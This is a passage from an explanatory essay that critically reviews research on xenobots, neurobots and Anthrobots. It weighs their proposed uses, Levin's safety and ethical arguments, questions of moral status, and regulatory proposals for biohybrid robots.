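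Later research in Levin's field examines memory. Cowing (2026), in *Behavioral, Physiological, and Transcriptional Mechanisms of Memory in a Synthetic Living Construct*, reproduced the abstract of a preprint in which experimenters briefly exposed plain xenobots to an extract of frog embryo cells or to ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells and leaks from injured ones. Both changed how the xenobots swam, although their cilia beat as before. The experimenters measured flow for four xenobots exposed to the extract and five exposed to ATP. The abstract reports "long-term, stimulus-specific memories" that differed between the two chemicals and were detectable in gene activity and physiology.

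A change of course without a change in beating does suggest that the cells respond to what is in the water. But "memory" here means a lasting trace of a particular event, which would include a scar. The approach that Levin himself recommended with Abramson requires learning to show in behaviour, so the xenobots would need to react differently to a later stimulus because of what had happened to them before.

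Adding neurons is one possible way to get sense-guided movement. Fotowat and colleagues took apart animal caps from about 50 embryos and kept the cells separate for three hours, which turns them towards becoming nerve cells. They put clumps of these cells into fresh caps before the caps closed. The implants grew into active neurons, and some sent fibres towards the ciliated surface. The team then filmed 46 of these "neurobots" and 48 plain xenobots for half an hour each. The two groups did not differ significantly in distance travelled or average speed, but the neurobots were less often motionless. They also scored higher (P = 0.039) on an index that counts the distinct rhythms in a path, where a steady circle scores one.

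It is not clear that the neurons caused this. Control bodies, implanted with cells that had not been apart long enough to become neural, also scored somewhat higher than plain xenobots, though not significantly. Neurobots with more nerve growth did not have more complex paths, and neurobots also had fewer ciliated cells for their size than plain xenobots, which alone could change their movement. A seizure-inducing drug made the paths of 14 of 16 plain xenobots simpler, while most neurobots' paths became more complex. That difference (P = 0.01) suggests the neurons may play a role, but the drug clearly acts on other cells too. Fotowat and colleagues say that how far neural growth contributes to complexity "remains elusive". In IFLScience's *Robots made from living cells get upgraded*, Levin presented the work as a test of whether a nervous system can develop at all in a body that evolution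 never shaped, and the neurobots clearly show that it can.

Machines with artificial parts have got further than xenobots with sensing and response. *Walking biohybrid robots combine embedded electronics with organic muscles* (Thompson, 2026) describes walkers whose lab-grown muscles contain conductive fibres. The fibres stimulate the muscle and carry feedback from it, which gives the walkers a loop between sensing and control that xenobots lack. Pai and colleagues suggest adding this loop from outside, with a controller that tracks a xenobot and adjusts the sound to steer it. That could be very useful, but the controller would do the sensing rather than the xenobot.

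### Designing and building the next machines

Kriegman would get his gradients from a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change to any part of a body would affect its speed. The program can then adjust all the parts at once to make the body faster. Kriegman expects this to cut computing time by several orders of magnitude. The essay cites one such simulator for soft robots, from 2019. The method needs quantities that can vary smoothly, but each cube in the first xenobot designs was either muscle, skin or empty. A programmer would have to let each cube be partly muscle during the search and then round it off to something that Blackiston could build.

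Faster software also wouldn't speed up the slowest step, which is making the bodies by hand. *AggreBots* addresses this step with modules of ciliated tissue, which researchers join one by one to configure the finished body. Fotowat and colleagues want machines that implant a set number of cells, because no two of their neurobots had the same nerve layout.

Levin's anatomical compiler is much further off. Pai and colleagues describe some of the genes they studied as candidate "control knobs" for making xenobots of other shapes, but they have not yet manipulated those genes. Anthrobots assemble themselves without being sculpted, in line with Levin's approach, but they range from 30 to 500 micrometres across.

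## What does the essay say about uses, safety and ethics, and does it hold up?

In his commentary, Levin imagines biobots shaping lab-grown tissue, sensing and cleaning in industrial plants, cleaning up the environment, and working inside the body against injury, microbes and cancer. He also recommends them as a cheap, safe model for science teaching. He thinks cells suit these jobs because they are soft and biodegradable and can already sense, move and process chemicals in ways that engineers cannot match. His larger hope is medicine that might not use xenobots at all. Experiments on xenobots could help biologists learn how groups of cells build a particular shape. That knowledge could lead to the anatomical compiler, and then to treatments that get a patient's own cells to repair birth defects and injuries.

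Kriegman is much more guarded in his part of the essay. He writes that xenobots "cannot solve any problems at all" and that biological robots may never become a viable technology. He admits that the team has promoted several of the uses on Levin's list, and says a compelling purpose helps when talking to journalists and funding agencies. He still thinks the research is worthwhile, because engineers will eventually use what they learn from it to build useful machines, whether from cells, steel or silicone.

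Levin mostly writes about what biobots "could" do, so he doesn't strictly contradict Kriegman, but only Kriegman tells readers how far off the uses are.

### Results by late 2026

None of the practical uses had got beyond the laboratory dish by late 2026:

| Proposed use | Closest result |
|---|---|
| Shaping lab-grown tissue | Xenobots pushed loose frog cells into balls; Anthrobots helped nerve cells grow across a scratch |
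| Industrial sensing | Xenobots recorded light with an added protein, and swam differently when the dish vibrated or after contact with certain chemicals |
| Environmental cleanup | Xenobots swept dye particles into heaps |
| Medicine inside the body | None; xenobots carried objects only in simulation |
| Teaching | Levin names one effort, Frugal Science, but reports no results |
| Regenerative medicine through an anatomical compiler | Nobody has built the compiler |

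The Anthrobot result, which Gumuskaya and colleagues reported in 2023, comes closest to a medical use, but it involved a layer of nerve cells in a dish, not an injured animal. *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* still says that biobots "show promise" for sensing and delivery inside the body. *Nano bio-robots* (2025), a review of drug delivery, puts delivery by bio-robots at the proof-of-concept stage.

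Xenobots have pushed dye into heaps, but they are further from cleaning up pollution than this suggests. They gathered whatever lay in their path, and the dye stayed in the dish. A useful machine would have to find a pollutant, leave everything else alone, and then destroy the pollutant or carry it away.

In their 2022 article for GESDA, the team expected biosensors to come first, perhaps to detect pathogens or gas leaks. They said medical uses were "many years away" because of clinical testing. That order still looks sensible, since the later experiments on sound and chemicals were about sensing.

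Fauna, the company Levin and Bongard co-founded, has also started with detection. According to The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*, it was "exploring" whether xenobots could find tiny amounts of PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals that build up in people and the environment. A xenobot that found a molecule would signal to others, which would amplify the signal in a chain reaction. The company also suggested letting xenobots swim through a blood sample, outside the patient, and bind to cancer cells. Nobody has yet shown that xenobots have the abilities both plans need, such as recognising a particular molecule and signalling to other xenobots.

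Fauna Systems compares biobots to sheepdogs on its website, as the team did in the video that Knoepfler disliked, but says only that they "may eventually work in a similar way". The company also invites outside partners to help it discover "where this technology matters most", so it apparently hasn't yet found a problem that needs the technology.

Machines that combine muscle with artificial parts are ahead in steering. MIT News' *Powered by muscle cells, a paper-thin robot swims through watery maze* (2026) describes a soft robot that flaps through water in response to flashes of light. This is also a laboratory demonstration, but an operator can control where the robot goes.

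### Levin's safety case

Levin argues that biobots are much easier to contain than engineered bacteria, viruses and crops, and have much better safety profiles. He uses xenobots as his example because they live only in very specific environments, depend heavily on people to make them, and biodegrade quickly.

The strongest reason is that xenobots can replicate only when someone supplies loose frog cells, which ponds and rivers don't contain. A xenobot that escaped today would swim for a week or two, use up the energy stored in its cells and die.

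The claim about specific environments is weaker, and Kriegman undercuts it in the same essay. He explains that the team chose frog cells because xenobots survive in fresh water without food, while robots made from mammal cells would need growth factors, nutrients and carefully controlled carbon dioxide. Fresh water is common, and an escaped xenobot would probably end up in it.

Fast decay helps, but it doesn't remove every risk. In *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research*, Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues (2024) imagine ocean-cleaning robots with invertebrate muscles. The robots stay near where they are released, break down microplastics and eventually degrade, but sea animals eat some of them before they do, and the plastic enters the food chain. A xenobot that collected a toxin could cause the same problem well within its two-week lifespan.

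Levin compares xenobots with engineered bacteria and viruses, which can multiply by themselves, so almost anything that can't will look safe beside them. In *Xenobots*, Knoepfler compared them with ordinary machines instead, and found no evidence for the claim in press reports of the first study that xenobots were safer. Levin's comparison doesn't help a city choose between a xenobot and an electronic sensor for monitoring a river. Knoepfler also warned that a patient's immune system would probably treat xenobots as foreign, though robots made from the patient's own cells might avoid this.

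The biggest problem is that Levin's case describes unmodified xenobots, and the researchers intend to modify them. Levin writes that engineers will "certainly" add DNA circuits and nanomaterials. Kriegman and colleagues went further in 2020, imagining xenobots with added proteins that would find and digest toxic waste, and with reproductive systems so that they could do this at scale. For reproduction, they suggested borrowing from planarians, flatworms that multiply by splitting in two. They also called the xenobots' limited lifespan a safety feature, but only "in the absence of specific metabolic engineering".

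These changes would make xenobots more useful by removing the limits that make them safe. Xenobots are fairly safe to release because someone must build them by hand and they die within two weeks, but nobody could clean an ocean with them for the same reasons. Levin's safety argument is mostly sound for existing xenobots, but each modified version would need a new safety argument.

### What Bongard and Levin had written before

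Bongard makes no safety argument in his commentary. He had covered the subject in a two-page article on ethics in 2020, written with Levin and Jeantine Lunshof, a bioethicist at Harvard. Levin cites the article in the essay but leaves out most of its warnings.

Levin, Bongard and Lunshof expected future biobots to have metabolic pathways that lengthen their lives, and said such biobots would need a kill switch. They warned that self-propagating biobots would enter food chains and ecosystems unprepared for them. They compared the unresolved policy questions to those about gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. They also gave the reassurance that xenobots could not reproduce. The replication study contradicted this about a year later, although nothing it showed could happen outside a laboratory.

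They also warned that an algorithm used for automated design may solve a problem in a way its user did not want. This had already happened, harmlessly, when the team's first search produced bounding designs that nobody could build. Their remedy was to make small changes under close monitoring.

Blackiston and colleagues accepted that malicious people could make dangerous living machines, and that rules for scientists might not stop them. But they considered the risk far lower than that from viruses and bacteria, which already reproduce very well in nature, and concluded that vigorous research was a better response than holding research back.

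Coghlan and Leins were more worried. In *Living robots*, they suggested that biobots might carry harmful agents in warfare or assassinations, that cheap equipment might allow "garage" production, and that long-lived or reproducing biobots could disrupt the life cycles of wild organisms. Present xenobots would make poor weapons, since they need water and nobody can aim them. The ecological worry is more serious because the damage could happen without anyone intending it, but it too depends on abilities that xenobots don't have.

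A week after the replication study, an article in The Conversation noted that treaties on biological and chemical weapons already ban hostile uses, but that the rules for other uses are less clear. It also raised the old fear of "grey goo", in which tiny machines turn everything around them into copies of themselves. Xenobots are a bad example of this because they don't feed on their surroundings and would soon run out of loose frog cells.

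### The cost of not doing the research

Levin's main ethical argument is that people who assess the risks of a technology often forget the cost of going without it. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Humans and animals suffer enormously because biologists don't understand how to control living systems as wholes.
2. Research on biobots could improve that understanding and lead to treatments for birth defects, injury, cancer and degenerative disease.
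3. People have a moral duty to pursue research that can relieve such suffering.
4. So any assessment of the risks must also count the treatments that patients would lose if the research stopped.

Levin puts it more strongly in *Ethics and the New Biology*, a lecture to ethics students. He says that many discussions of risk start from the unspoken assumption that everything is fine now and scientists should not spoil it. He says he gets about a dozen emails a day from people in extreme pain or illness, and calls it "moral cowardice" to leave the situation alone.

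The conclusion in step 4 is reasonable, and it would apply to any medical research. Step 1 is too sweeping, because a lot of suffering isn't caused by gaps in our knowledge of biology. Many people die of diseases that doctors already know how to treat, and farm animals suffer because of how people keep them.

Most of the argument's force depends on step 2. Suppose that xenobot research raises the chance of new treatments by p, and that these treatments would do an amount of good B. Suppose it also raises the chance of some harm H by q, and that the same money and people would do an amount of good A in other research. Then the research is worth doing if

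p × B > q × H + A

The benefits could be huge, but their size doesn't settle anything while their probability is unknown. Levin doesn't estimate that probability, and "could" is compatible with a very small one. Kriegman's doubts about the technology make benefits from medical xenobots less likely, but they have less effect on Levin's indirect route, which requires only knowledge.

The easily overlooked term A is an opportunity cost too. The Innovator reports that Levin and Bongard received $8.3 million in US federal funding to develop ways of manufacturing xenobots at scale. That money could have paid for other research on regeneration, including Levin's own. In the lecture, he describes making frogs regrow legs they would not normally regrow, using drugs that act on ion channels, which control the flow of charged particles into and out of cells. Toes appeared within 45 days. He doesn't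 describe xenobots as playing any part in that work. The work is good evidence that studying signals between cells can lead to medicine, but much weaker evidence that patients need xenobots.

Still, q × H is tiny for a ball of frog skin in a dish, so even a modest p could justify laboratory work. The argument is weaker for releasing modified xenobots into rivers, where q × H would be larger. It also gives little reason to object to containment rules or kill switches, unless they would greatly delay treatments.

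### Replacing laboratory animals

In the journal version, Levin extends the duty to laboratory animals, which "simplified constructs" could partly replace. The preprint by Blackiston and colleagues doesn't make this point. Replacing animals this way is plausible for some tests. For instance, a ball of ciliated skin might show whether a chemical stops cilia from beating. But it has no brain, gut or blood supply, so it can't show how a drug affects a whole body.

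Making xenobots also uses up frog embryos, sometimes dozens in a single experiment. Using embryos instead of adult animals is an improvement if embryos matter less, and most people would probably say that frog embryos matter less than adult frogs. Anthrobots avoid the question because they grow from adult human cells.

### Existential risk and energy

Levin also claims that the research addresses "a key component of avoiding existential risk for humanity", meaning threats such as human extinction. He reasons that people need to get better at predicting systems whose parts are themselves competent, such as xenobots. The article with Bongard and Lunshof includes financial markets, traffic and networks of connected devices among such systems, and describes biobots as a good place to practise.

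The need is real, but neither text shows that lessons from xenobots would carry over to very different systems, such as markets. Traders read the news and change their strategy when others work it out, whereas a xenobot, on Kriegman's account, is a bundle of motors. To support the claim, someone would have to develop a prediction method on swarms of xenobots and then show that it also works on one of these other systems. Until then, existential risk adds very little to the case for the research.

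Kriegman's main ethical worry is the carbon footprint of computer simulation, which he calls "arguably the most pressing ethical concern of xenobot research". Simulation let the team reject billions of bad designs without building them, which saved laboratory time and reduced biological waste, but it uses a lot of energy. This is partly why he wants design software that follows gradients.

He may be right about current xenobots, because the emissions are already happening and no ecological disaster has occurred. But he doesn't say how much energy is used, so readers can't tell whether the problem is large or only larger than the others. The ranking would also change if anyone planned to release a modified xenobot.

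### Which machines deserve moral concern?

An argument about how people should treat unfamiliar beings also appears only in the journal version. Levin writes that what a being is made of and where it came from may once have been reasonable guides, but are superficial. He points to a long history of people mistreating humans and animals over differences now widely seen as irrelevant. He wants moral concern to depend on deeper properties, such as agency and intelligence.

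It's easy to accept that if a machine could suffer, it wouldn't matter whether its parts came from a frog or a factory. Being made of frog skin therefore doesn't rule out moral concern for xenobots, but the argument doesn't show that they deserve it.

Coghlan and Leins focus on sentience, the capacity to feel, which they think might arise in biobots with nervous systems. *Bioengineering ethics for the age of microphysiological systems* (2025) holds that most collections of cells in a dish have value only as tools, with a possible exception for models of early embryos. Xenobots without nervous systems would not warrant moral concern under either view. Some people hold that every organism has moral status, and for them it matters whether Blackiston is right that xenobots are not organisms.

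Levin's own standard is harder to apply. With Bongard and Lunshof he wrote that the presence or absence of a nervous system does not settle the question, and he tells students in his lecture that there is intelligence "all the way down", including in the molecular networks inside cells. If intelligence calls for moral concern and every cell has some, then Blackiston may owe concern to the tissue he carves with a hot wire, and people may owe it to their own skin cells when they scratch. Levin needs either a threshold or a scale for how much concern each degree of intelligence deserves, but the essay offers neither.

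The question has become more practical since 2023 because neurobots have working neurons. Their slightly more complex swimming is not evidence that they feel anything. But if researchers keep adding nerve tissue, they will need to decide in advance what evidence would make them stop.

### Ethics and regulation since the essay

Mestre and colleagues found that their field had written little about ethics. A May 2023 search returned 1,648 publications on biohybrid devices. Only eleven had a word beginning with "ethic" in the title or abstract, and only five of those were relevant. Mestre and colleagues discuss weapons, unequal access to costly artificial limbs, and household robots that might one day feel pain.

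They also say that biologists have no quantitative laws for how living cells interact, so two robots made by the same process may not be even nominally identical. Neurobots, for example, vary in the layout of their nerves. This variation matters for safety because a regulator who tested one batch of xenobots would learn less about the next batch than if they were testing ordinary machines.

Most of their recommendations are modest. They want laboratories to train researchers in responsible conduct and include ethics statements in their papers, as many AI conferences already require. They also want university review boards to start considering the real-world effects of such research, and countries to agree on a common framework. They suggest that regulators might require ethical impact assessments and clear accountability for harm. They want researchers to act early, partly because a public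 panic could otherwise lead outsiders to impose blunt rules. The immediate steps are voluntary, so they would do little to restrain the malicious actors whom Levin, Bongard and Lunshof worried about.

*Bioprinting-Enabled Customization of Biohybrid Actuators* (2026), a review of muscle-powered devices, covers more everyday questions. It recommends that researchers who take muscle from animals use as few animals as possible and limit their suffering, and it raises the issue of feeding cells with serum from unborn calves. Researchers who use human cells have to consider the donor's consent and privacy, and who owns the material. Frog xenobots raise only the questions about animals, while Anthrobots also raise those about donors.
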